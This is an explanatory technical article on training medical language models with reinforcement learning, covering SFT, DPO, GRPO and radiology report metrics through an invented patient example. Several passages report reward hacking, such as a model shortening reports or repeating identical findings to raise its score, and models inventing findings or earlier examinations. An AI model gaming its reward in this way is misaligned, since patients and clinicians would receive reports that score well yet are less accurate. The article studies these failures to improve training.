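# Reinforcement learning for medical language models: radiology reports, record summaries, clinical questions and patient safety

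## Clinical text tasks and how reward training works

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Developers train the model on a very large body of general text and then adapt it to a particular job, a step called fine-tuning. In medicine, these jobs include writing radiology reports, summarising patient records and answering clinical questions.

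The established way to adapt a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce clinicians' texts word by word. Many medical systems now add a second stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes its own texts, a scoring procedure gives each finished text a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next word.

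A reward can measure something closer to clinical quality than similarity to an example text. But if it measures quality badly, training pushes the model towards text that scores well but serves patients worse. How much this matters depends on who reads the text and what they do with it.

### Three tasks, one patient

Mrs Novak, an invented patient, is 71. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and is allergic to penicillin. She comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. Her chest X-ray shows consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, here from pneumonia) at the base of the right lung. It shows no pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which can be an emergency.

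The first task is to turn a patient's X-ray into a report for the doctor treating her. A radiology report usually has two parts, which *RadHiera* (2025) describes as Findings, for what is visible, and Impression, for the diagnostic conclusions. Systems differ in what information they receive and which parts they write. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) give their model all the X-rays from one examination and the indication, which states why the doctor ordered them, and the model writes the Findings. UniRG-CXR, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, can also take the previous image and report, and it writes both parts. Earlier reports provide useful context, but a model may rely on them instead of interpreting the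 new image. On follow-up examinations, Liu and colleagues found that some general models scored barely better than a copy of the old report.

The second task is to summarize the record of Mrs Novak's stay, either for the next clinician or for her. The record shows that her doctors chose the antibiotic doxycycline because of her allergy. They also want a clotting test three days after she goes home, because antibiotics can strengthen the effect of warfarin. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) deals with the patient's version, in which a model turns the account of the hospital course into discharge instructions.

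The third task is answering clinical questions. Back at home, Mrs Novak asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her sore chest. The answer should tell her not to take it without speaking to her doctor, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. A clinician asking the same question might want more detail. Many different wordings would be good answers, so the model has no single text to match.

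A hallucination is a statement that the image, the record or the medical evidence does not support. Some hallucinations are contradictions: they conflict with something that the source shows or states. Others are fabrications about which the source contains nothing at all. An omission leaves out something that the reader needed for a safe decision. Mrs Novak's three texts could go wrong like this:

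| Text | Fabrication | Contradiction | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray report | "Unchanged since the film of last March" (there is no earlier film) | "Small left pneumothorax" | No mention of the consolidation |
| Discharge instructions | "You have a history of asthma" (nobody recorded one) | "You have no drug allergies" | No mention of the clotting test |
| Answer about ibuprofen | "Your doctor has already approved this" | "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" | A correct dose, and nothing about bleeding |

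The difference between contradiction and fabrication matters most for checking. A reviewer can catch the false statement about allergies by finding the entry for penicillin. The asthma has no such entry, so *CuraView* (2026) flags invented events as errors because they lack supporting evidence.

Papers define hallucination and omission differently. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, lists consequential omission as a type of hallucination and warns that leaving out a contraindication may do as much harm as inventing a fact. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* has a separate category, misinterpretation, for wrong reasoning about a finding that is in the report. Under the definitions used here, such reasoning is also a hallucination, because medical evidence does not support it. Omission needs the most judgement, because any summary deliberately leaves out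 most of the record. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts missing information as an omission only if it was in the reference text and necessary for safe and effective care.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often these errors occur in a related setting. They recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that a prompted language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two reviewers judged every sentence and marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. Major omissions therefore outnumbered major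 hallucinations by more than three to one in the same notes. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, the kind of error that word-by-word training is least able to prevent.

### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

For an input $x$ and a clinician's text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

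where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the policy gives the clinician's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. It adds 0.69 whether the token is "no" in "no pneumothorax" or "is" in "the heart is of normal size". *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites this loss as a reward and shows that only the reference token earns anything; every other token earns exactly zero. An accurate synonym therefore gets the same zero as a word that reverses the diagnosis.

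Scores that compare finished texts by counting shared words have the same weakness. *X-ray Made Simple* (2024) gives two sentences, one reporting a definite focal consolidation and the other reporting none, that score above 0.6 out of 1 when compared using BLEU-1, a measure of shared single words. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by only one word. Matching longer word sequences helps only partly because, as *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) pointed out, the negating word and the disease are often far apart in the sentence. *RadSight* (2026) describes the opposite fault, which is that these scores penalize "heart enlargement" where the reference has "cardiomegaly", though the two mean the same.

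SFT can teach a model when radiologists write "no", given enough examples, but it gives too much weight to common statements. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a model that always reports none will match most reference reports. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, argue that SFT favours frequent terms and stock sentences and neglects rare but important findings such as a tumour or fracture. Liu and colleagues add that a model trained by SFT picks up the phrasing of the hospitals in its training data and often does much worse on reports from elsewhere. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, describe the resulting reports as plausible but hallucinated, because the model relies more on language patterns than on the image.

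One fix within supervised training is to give clinically important words more weight. For reports on eye scans, *Weighting What Matters* (2026) multiplies the loss on these words by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1, so a mistake on "fluid" is penalized more than a mistake on "the". But somebody has to list the important words in advance, and the model still gets credit only for the wording in the reference.

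### Human feedback and preference pairs

Reward training scores the model's finished text. The version that became standard for general chatbots comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts. They then had people rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

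The reward model learns from preference pairs: two texts for the same input, one marked as better. It gives the preferred text $y_w$ and the rejected text $y_l$ a score each, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first text, and a lead of one point means 73%. The policy then maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

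$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty applies. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for texts like those it was trained on. A policy that moves too far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ will produce strange texts that the reward model overrates, or will repeat one high-scoring answer.

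InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from the input (21% of the time against 41%). InstructGPT had also been through SFT, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward. The people supplying the preferences agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) raises a further problem with summaries in general, which is that annotators form an overall impression, so a fluent text with a factual error can still be preferred. This is a worry for clinical text too, because someone comparing two versions of Mrs Novak's discharge instructions might well choose the friendlier one without checking the allergy.

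The final step of this recipe used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that needs yet another network, the value model, to predict how much reward a partly written text will earn. In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both extra networks. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift has an exact form:

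$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Put that difference into the reward model's loss and the result is a loss on the policy itself. Write $d(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive if training has made the text $y$ more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Then

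$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. The formula already controls drift, because the loss measures every change relative to the starting model.

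DPO suits errors that can be isolated in a pair of texts. For example, two sets of discharge instructions might differ only in the line about allergies. Ye and colleagues apply this principle by sampling two similarly worded summaries of one document, scoring both with two automatic measures of factual accuracy, and keeping the pair only if the measures agree on which is more accurate. Factual accuracy rose for several models, but the documents were news articles and Reddit posts, which are tidier than hospital records.

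DPO's weak point is that its preference pairs are fixed before training starts. If the policy begins to make a new kind of error during training, no pair corrects it. Poor pairs also hurt performance. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) made its rejected texts from randomly chosen wrong options in medical exam questions, and plain SFT beat DPO on all three reported measures with Qwen2.5-7B.

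### GRPO, step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores texts that the policy generates during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model on school and competition mathematics problems. GRPO drops PPO's value model, which is typically about as large as the policy, and instead compares each text with others generated for the same input.

Suppose the policy writes four reports on Mrs Novak's X-ray. A scoring program compares each with the radiologist's own report and gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest went to a report that missed the consolidation and invented a pneumothorax. The advantage of report $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

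$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.22. The advantages are therefore about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (This divides by the number of reports, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the formula. Dividing by one less gives a deviation of 0.26 and somewhat smaller advantages in the same order.) Training now makes every token of the two better reports more likely and every token of the two worse ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. For each token it maximises

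$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the report. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good report brings no further gain once it has become 1.2 times as likely. This clipping keeps any single update small.

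The last term is the drift penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates for each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. The penalty is zero for a token whose probability hasn't changed and 0.19 for one that has become twice as likely. The algorithm multiplies this penalty by $\beta$, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04. *DeepSeekMath* also sampled 64 answers per question.

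The advantage formula discards both the absolute level of the rewards and their spread, which matters for clinical use. Four very poor reports scoring 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 produce the same advantages as the four above, so training reinforces the best of a bad group as strongly as a good report. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 also give the same advantages, although gaps that small may be noise in the scoring program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists the extra weight this gives to low-variation groups among the method's biases. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from them. Lu and colleagues made use of this by favouring X-rays on which the model's sampled reports disagreed about the diagnosis, and training on a fifth of the data then matched training on the whole set.

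A more troublesome feature of GRPO is that it applies one advantage to the whole report. If the report that scored 0.8 also contains the false line about last March, GRPO makes that line more likely along with everything else. To address this, Lu and colleagues give diagnostic words a larger share of the advantage, and Zhao and colleagues compute separate advantages for the model's written reasoning and its list of diagnoses. Both methods direct the update more precisely, but neither can detect an error that the score doesn't reflect.

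By 2026, medical text models are usually trained with SFT followed by GRPO. Liu and colleagues use this method for chest X-rays, and *MedGuideX* (2026) uses it for questions about clinical guidelines. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses it for patients' free-form questions, with rewards based on a rubric (a weighted list of criteria). In *Astra* (2026), which writes reports on CT scans, adding GRPO after SFT improved clinical scores on the project's own data and on six outside datasets, with larger gains where the data differed most from the training set. DPO also remains in use, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several medical models that use it. PPO with a learned reward model is older, and *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes a shift from it towards GRPO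 and its variants for work that needs reasoning.

GRPO is not reliably stable. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, it gave the best results on one model but collapsed in every configuration on Qwen2.5-7B. Developers also disagree about the drift penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) keeps it with $\beta$ at 0.02, while *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) sets $\beta$ to zero and relies on clipping. Clipping is not equivalent to the penalty because it limits each step, and many small steps in one direction can still move the policy far from where it began.

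### What the reward cannot detect

These algorithms get information about clinical quality only through the reward or the preference labels, so training improves only what those signals measure. Liu and colleagues tested this fairly directly. Their full reward combined several automatic report scores, including one that counts clinical errors. With the full reward, errors per report fell steadily during training. When they removed the error-counting score and trained again, errors fluctuated without consistent improvement.

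A reward can also improve one part of a report while leaving another poor. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model for locating regions of the chest as well as for describing them. The model located the regions correctly but wrote identical findings for different ones. The paper interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* gives a reward of 1.0 for a correct true-or-false verdict with at least 50 words of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This stops the model from giving bare verdicts, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is good.

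In Lu and colleagues' system, a program extracts 14 disease labels, each positive or negative, from the generated report and from the radiologist's, and the main reward compares the two sets. This comparison would detect the pneumothorax wrongly reported for Mrs Novak. It would not detect an error that put her consolidation in the left lung, because the labels do not record the side. The sentence about last March does not change any label either, so the report gets the same reward with or without it, and the update does nothing to remove it.

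## Fabricated and missed findings in radiology reports

Some automatic scores detect errors that the 14 disease labels miss, and most methods for training report-writing models now combine several scores. All of these scores compare the model's report with the reference, which is the report a radiologist wrote about the same image.

### What each score counts

CheXbert is the program that extracts the 14 labels for the reward that Lu and colleagues use. They include consolidation, fracture, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and "no finding", and only the positive ones enter the scores below. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reference also has, and it falls when the model invents findings. Recall is the share of the reference's labels that the model also has, and it falls when the model misses findings. F1 combines the two:

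$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the number of labels in the model's report, $b$ the number in the reference, and $m$ the number they share. Micro-averaging pools all the labels, so common findings dominate. Macro-averaging works out F1 for each label first, so a rare fracture counts as much as a common effusion.

RadGraph F1 is a more detailed metric. A program marks the anatomical terms and observations in each report, labels each observation as present or absent, and links related terms, such as a consolidation and the lung base where it lies. The score measures the overlap between the two reports' terms and links.

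RadCliQ is a weighted combination of four other scores. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, list them as RadGraph F1, the similarity of the CheXbert labels, BLEU and BERTScore. The last two measure wording. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore also gives credit for words of similar meaning. RadCliQ's designers chose the weights to agree with radiologists' judgements.

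GREEN uses a language model as a judge to list the findings on which the reports agree and the clinically significant errors. The score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and errors.

Suppose the radiologist wrote about Mrs Novak: "Consolidation at the right base. Small effusion. No pneumothorax," and the model wrote: "Consolidation at the left base, unchanged since last March. No pneumothorax." The model put the consolidation on the wrong side, missed the effusion and invented an earlier film.

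CheXbert assigns one positive label to the model's report and two to the reference. They share one, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. RadGraph extracts six terms from the reference (consolidation, right, base, small, effusion, and pneumothorax marked absent) and five from the model's report (consolidation, left, base, unchanged, and pneumothorax marked absent). Three match, so F1 for terms is 0.55. Each report also has three links, and only the one between consolidation and base matches, so F1 for links is 0.33. The average is 0.44, although versions of RadGraph F1 differ in how strictly they match. A GREEN judge would probably count one matched finding, the absent pneumothorax, and three errors, for a score of 0.25.

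RadCliQ includes a BERTScore, which only a neural network can compute, so this example assumes a value of 0.60. Liu and colleagues train with a version of RadCliQ in which higher scores are better. It weights BERTScore at 0.370, label similarity (0.71 here) at 0.253, RadGraph F1 at 0.377 and BLEU at zero, which gives the report a score of 0.57.

Correcting one error at a time shows what each score is sensitive to:

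| Model's report | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| With the correct side | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| With the effusion added | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Without the invented comparison | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Removing the invented comparison gives the smallest gain on every score it affects. RadGraph F1 also depends heavily on wording. "Airspace disease in the right lower zone. A little pleural fluid. No pneumothorax" is a fair description of the same film, but it shares only two terms and no links with the reference, so it scores about 0.13, far below the report with three errors.

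None of these scores uses the X-ray itself. If the radiologist overlooked an effusion, a model that correctly reports it loses points. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, use a better standard for one of their tests, in which three radiologists independently labelled 200 examinations and the majority decided each label. These labels still depend on reading the X-ray, and a doctor may learn the patient's true condition only from a CT scan or from what happens later.

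### Rewards that combine several scores

UniRG-CXR uses the most data of the systems discussed here that are trained by rewarding free-text reports. It starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that accepts images and text. *UniRG*, Microsoft's account of the project, reports training data from more than 560,000 examinations of 226,000 patients at over 80 institutions. Much of the data comes from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of a Boston hospital's X-rays and reports that nearly every study in this field uses.

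After SFT, Liu and colleagues ran GRPO in two stages, with 16 sampled reports per X-ray. The first stage used the weighted sum worked out above as the reward. The second stage added CheXprompt, in which a judge counts the clinical errors in a report. A report with $n$ errors received an extra $0.5/(n+1)$. This formula rewards removing the last error much more than improving a bad report. Going from one error to none adds 0.25 to the reward, while going from ten errors to five adds about 0.04.

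In a comparison using only MIMIC-CXR, the reciprocal of RadCliQ (higher is better) was 0.962 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 0.950 after reinforcement learning without SFT, and 1.110 after both. Reinforcement learning alone also gave a lower RadGraph F1 than SFT (0.198 against 0.236), which Liu and colleagues attribute to that score's sensitivity to phrasing.

ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, ranks systems by the same reciprocal of RadCliQ. As of 22 January 2026, UniRG-CXR led on all four of its test sets, both for Findings alone and for Findings with Impression. It beat the previous best system by more than 50% on two of them, ReXGradient (10,000 private examinations from 67 American sites) and IU X-ray (590 examinations). A 50% rise in the reciprocal means that RadCliQ fell by a third, but the model didn't necessarily make a third fewer errors.

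The CheXprompt judge found at most one clinical error in 21.3% of UniRG-CXR's reports, compared with 16.1% for MedVersa and 3.1% for MedGemma, two earlier medical models. It found four or more errors in 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. UniRG-CXR did better on this measure, but nearly four in five of its reports still had at least two errors. CheXprompt was also part of the training reward, so its scores were the most likely to improve. Liu and colleagues do not separate invented findings from missed ones.

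Gundersen and colleagues obtained similar gains on a model called RadVLM with a simpler reward, RadCliQ alone. They first trained the model on over a million image and text pairs, then ran 300 steps of GRPO with eight reports per X-ray. CheXbert micro-F1 rose from 49.0 to 57.0 out of 100 and RadGraph F1 from 19.0 to 25.8. GREEN, which was not in the reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7. Macro-F1 rose less, from 30.5 to 33.4, so the gains were probably concentrated in common findings. It also stayed below the 39.2 of LLaVA-Rad, an older model without this training.

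### Very short reports and always-normal reports

When Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM with RadGraph F1 as the only reward, its average report shrank from 207 characters to 93. RadGraph F1 barely rose, from 19.0 to 20.1, while CheXbert micro-F1 fell from 49.0 to 34.1 and GREEN from 29.1 to 23.5, a result they call reward hacking. It may have happened because they used a strict variant of RadGraph F1. If a finding counts only when its links match too, each added detail is another chance of a mismatch, so a short stock phrase is safer. They did not test this explanation.

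One remedy is to deduct points for what the model leaves out. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) trains a model to record findings from an X-ray, so that a judge can use the record to check a report. The checklist has 12 findings, and models trained with reinforcement learning left some of them out. A follow-up run subtracted 0.25 times the missing share of the checklist from the reward. Every record then listed all 12 findings, about two more than the comparison records. The model could avoid the deduction by writing "absent" for each finding without detecting anything, so the accuracy part of the reward has to discourage this.

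A model can also write reports of ordinary length that are nearly always the same. If 80 of 100 examinations are normal, a model that always writes "normal" is right 80 times. A reader who recognises 70% of abnormal examinations (the sensitivity) and 75% of normal ones (the specificity) correctly classifies 14 of the 20 abnormal examinations and 60 of the 80 normal ones, or 74 in total. The model therefore earns more than the reader under a reward that counts correct verdicts, although it misses all 20 patients with an abnormality and the reader misses six.

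GRPO makes it hard for a model to break the habit of reporting no abnormality. Once every sampled report for an X-ray reads "no abnormality", all the rewards in the group are equal and the update is zero. In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, with GRPO and without any SFT, and it fell back on generic statements of no finding. Chen, Yu and colleagues had a related problem with the same model. In the first 50 steps, every report in about 30% of groups received a reward of zero.

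Zhang and colleagues' solution is to correct some of the reports during training. Half of the reports in each group come straight from the policy, and the other half are edited copies. A program compares the clinical terms in each copy with those in the reference report. If the model wrote "no focal consolidation" about Mrs Novak, the program replaces that sentence with the radiologist's sentence about the consolidation. It can also delete a sentence about a finding that the reference lacks, or add a reference sentence about a finding that the model missed. The edited copies usually get higher rewards than the originals, which restores the differences within the group that GRPO needs to learn. The reward is the unweighted sum of CheXbert micro-F1, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, which compares medical terms and tolerates synonyms.

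These are the results on MIMIC-CXR, where the reinforcement learning runs used about a quarter of the training data:

| Training | CheXbert micro-F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.268 |
| SFT alone | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.358 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.363 |
| SFT, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.383 |

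SFT prevents the worst of the collapse, but ordinary GRPO still lowered the label score afterwards. Most of the recovery came from a change to the advantage formula, which Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work. The edits added another 0.012 to the label score and more to the GREEN score. On ReXGradient, EditGRPO barely changed micro-F1, from 0.404 after SFT to 0.406.

The collapsed model scored 0.268 on GREEN, higher than MedGemma's 0.225 in the same test, although MedGemma's label score was more than three times as high. This is probably because GREEN gives credit for each matching normal statement, and several such statements apply to most films.

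### Trading missed findings against invented ones

OraPO, a method from Chen, Yu and colleagues, takes a different approach to groups of sampled reports that receive no reward. When the sampled reports fail, it gives more weight to a DPO update that treats the radiologist's report as the preferred text and the model's own attempts as rejected. The main reward comes from a language model that extracts the individual claims in a report and compares them with the reference's disease labels. A model trained with OraPO on 1,000 examinations from CheXpert Plus, a public collection of about 223,000 X-rays and reports, reached a macro-F1 of 0.341. The best earlier system, MambaXray-L, reached 0.335 after training on 1.27 million samples.

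The two systems had nearly the same F1 but very different precision and recall. MambaXray-L had a precision of 0.377 and a recall of 0.319, while OraPO had a precision of 0.237 and a recall of 0.832. OraPO missed far fewer findings, but for a typical label, about three of every four of its positive statements had no support in the reference. OraPO also had low precision (0.234) and higher recall (0.641) on the 200 examinations with labels from three radiologists.

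The formula for F1 goes some way towards explaining this. If a report names one more disease that has a probability $p$ of being in the reference, the numerator grows by $2p$ on average and the denominator by 1. The score therefore rises, roughly, whenever

$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If a report scores 0.34, naming any disease with more than a 17% chance of being present raises its expected score. OraPO's formula can give recall extra weight, which would lower this threshold further. Chen, Yu and colleagues defend the result on clinical grounds, arguing that a missed abnormality can delay treatment, while a false one usually only requires an extra check by the radiologist who reviews the draft. That defence depends on the radiologist catching the false findings, and a draft in which most of the findings are false may not save any time.

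Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, leave the choice to the user. Their clinical reward is

$$R = \lambda \cdot \text{precision} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{recall}$$

Training uses a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each example and gives it to the model as input, so the model learns to write for every setting. A hospital could then choose a low $\lambda$ for screening, where a missed finding is the greater worry, and a high one for confirming a diagnosis. The overall reward was 90% clinical and 10% wording. On 3,858 MIMIC-CXR test examinations, precision rose and recall fell steadily as $\lambda$ increased, and F1 was highest at 0.3.

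At that setting F1 was 0.571, compared with 0.505 for MLRG, the best of the seven baselines. Because these are micro-averages, one can convert them into counts. The last two columns give the number of labels missed and the number of unsupported labels added for every 100 positive labels in the radiologists' reports:

| System (MIMIC-CXR) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
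| MLRG | 0.549 | 0.468 | 0.505 | 53 | 38 |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.505 | 0.656 | 0.571 | 34 | 64 |
| OraPO | 0.342 | 0.811 | 0.481 | 19 | 156 |

The method with the best F1 misses about a third fewer labels than MLRG and produces about two thirds more unsupported ones. Someone who saw only the F1 column might conclude that it hallucinates less. (The comparison is approximate, since papers differ in how they treat findings that the radiologist called uncertain, and a wrong "no finding" also counts as an unsupported label.)

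Rewards do not always have this effect. In the same paper's ablation, a version with neither the clinical reward nor GRPO-style group comparison had a precision of 0.392 and a recall of 0.335. Adding the clinical reward alone raised precision to 0.590 and left recall at 0.330. This cut unsupported labels from about 52 to 23 per 100 reference labels, while the number of missed labels barely changed. Adding the group comparison as well doubled recall but lowered precision somewhat. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation with Evidence-aware Rewards* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors further, using distinct signals for findings that the model got right, missed or invented.

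### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare a film with earlier ones, so their reports often contain phrases like "unchanged" and "again noted". Many training sets pair such a report with only the current image. SFT then teaches the model to write comparisons without evidence, even for patients who have never had an X-ray before. Chen, Jin and colleagues list such reports among the flaws in their training data. In one of their examples, an older baseline model that received a single film starts its report with "as compared to the previous radiograph".

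Scoring against the reference report can encourage the habit. Suppose a patient had an earlier film that the model never received, and the radiologist wrote that the enlarged heart was "stable". A model that guesses "stable" matches the reference and earns a higher RadGraph F1. If most patients' findings change little between films, the guess will often be right. The score then rewards the model for stating something it could not know, and the model also writes "stable" for Mrs Novak, who has no earlier film.

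Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO to train models not to invent earlier examinations. DPO trains a model to prefer one report over another, so it suits errors that can be isolated as the difference between two reports. The training reduced the number of lines with invented examinations by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while clinical accuracy scores were maintained. The result covers only one kind of hallucination, but it is one of the few in this field based on a direct count of a specific kind.

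Other groups clean the data instead. Gundersen and colleagues test on reports without references to earlier studies, and *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* removes such references from all its reports because a single image cannot support them. This eliminates the source of the error but loses useful information about how the patient has changed. When treating pneumonia, a doctor often most wants to know whether the consolidation has shrunk.

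Liu and colleagues keep the comparisons with earlier films, and they give UniRG-CXR the previous image and report, where they exist, as evidence for them. Its reports were better for patients with more previous examinations and best for films that showed no change, as expected if it reuses some of the old report. But it clearly beat a plain copy of the old report when a disease was new, worse or better, so copying cannot account for all of the gain. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the model still fabricates a comparison when it has no earlier film.

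### Fewer errors or closer wording

A higher score could mean that the model invents less, misses less, or writes more like the radiologists in the test set. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated wording from content in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*. Earlier work with DPO used the radiologist's report as the preferred text and the model's as the rejected one, but the two differ in style as well as in facts. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o correct the facts in the model's report but keep its style, and used the result as the preferred text. They also added a second image for which the model's original report would have been correct, and made the original the preferred text for that image, so the model had to use the image to tell which report was better.

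With the rewritten reports, CheXbert micro-F1 on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.627 after SFT to 0.654. When Hu and colleagues used the radiologists' original reports as the preferred texts instead, the model's wording moved slightly closer to the radiologists', as measured by BLEU, but its findings became less accurate, with micro-F1 falling to about 0.64. EditGRPO shows the reverse, with a better label score but a lower RadGraph F1 than SFT. Lu and colleagues also give wording little weight in their reward, which is CheXbert F1 alone in the first phase of training, with a small amount of BLEU added in the second.

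The RadVLM result is harder to explain by wording or length. GREEN was not part of the reward, and although Gundersen and colleagues warn that longer reports can inflate it, it rose while the average report shortened from 207 characters to 171. Results from other hospitals also suggest that these models learn more than a house style. Liu and colleagues trained a version without IU X-ray data, and it beat earlier models on both IU X-ray and 11,815 examinations from a private collection. Zhang and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on PadChest-GR, a separate and smaller collection. The average over all scores was 0.174 after SFT and 0.260 after EditGRPO, a large relative gain from a very low base.

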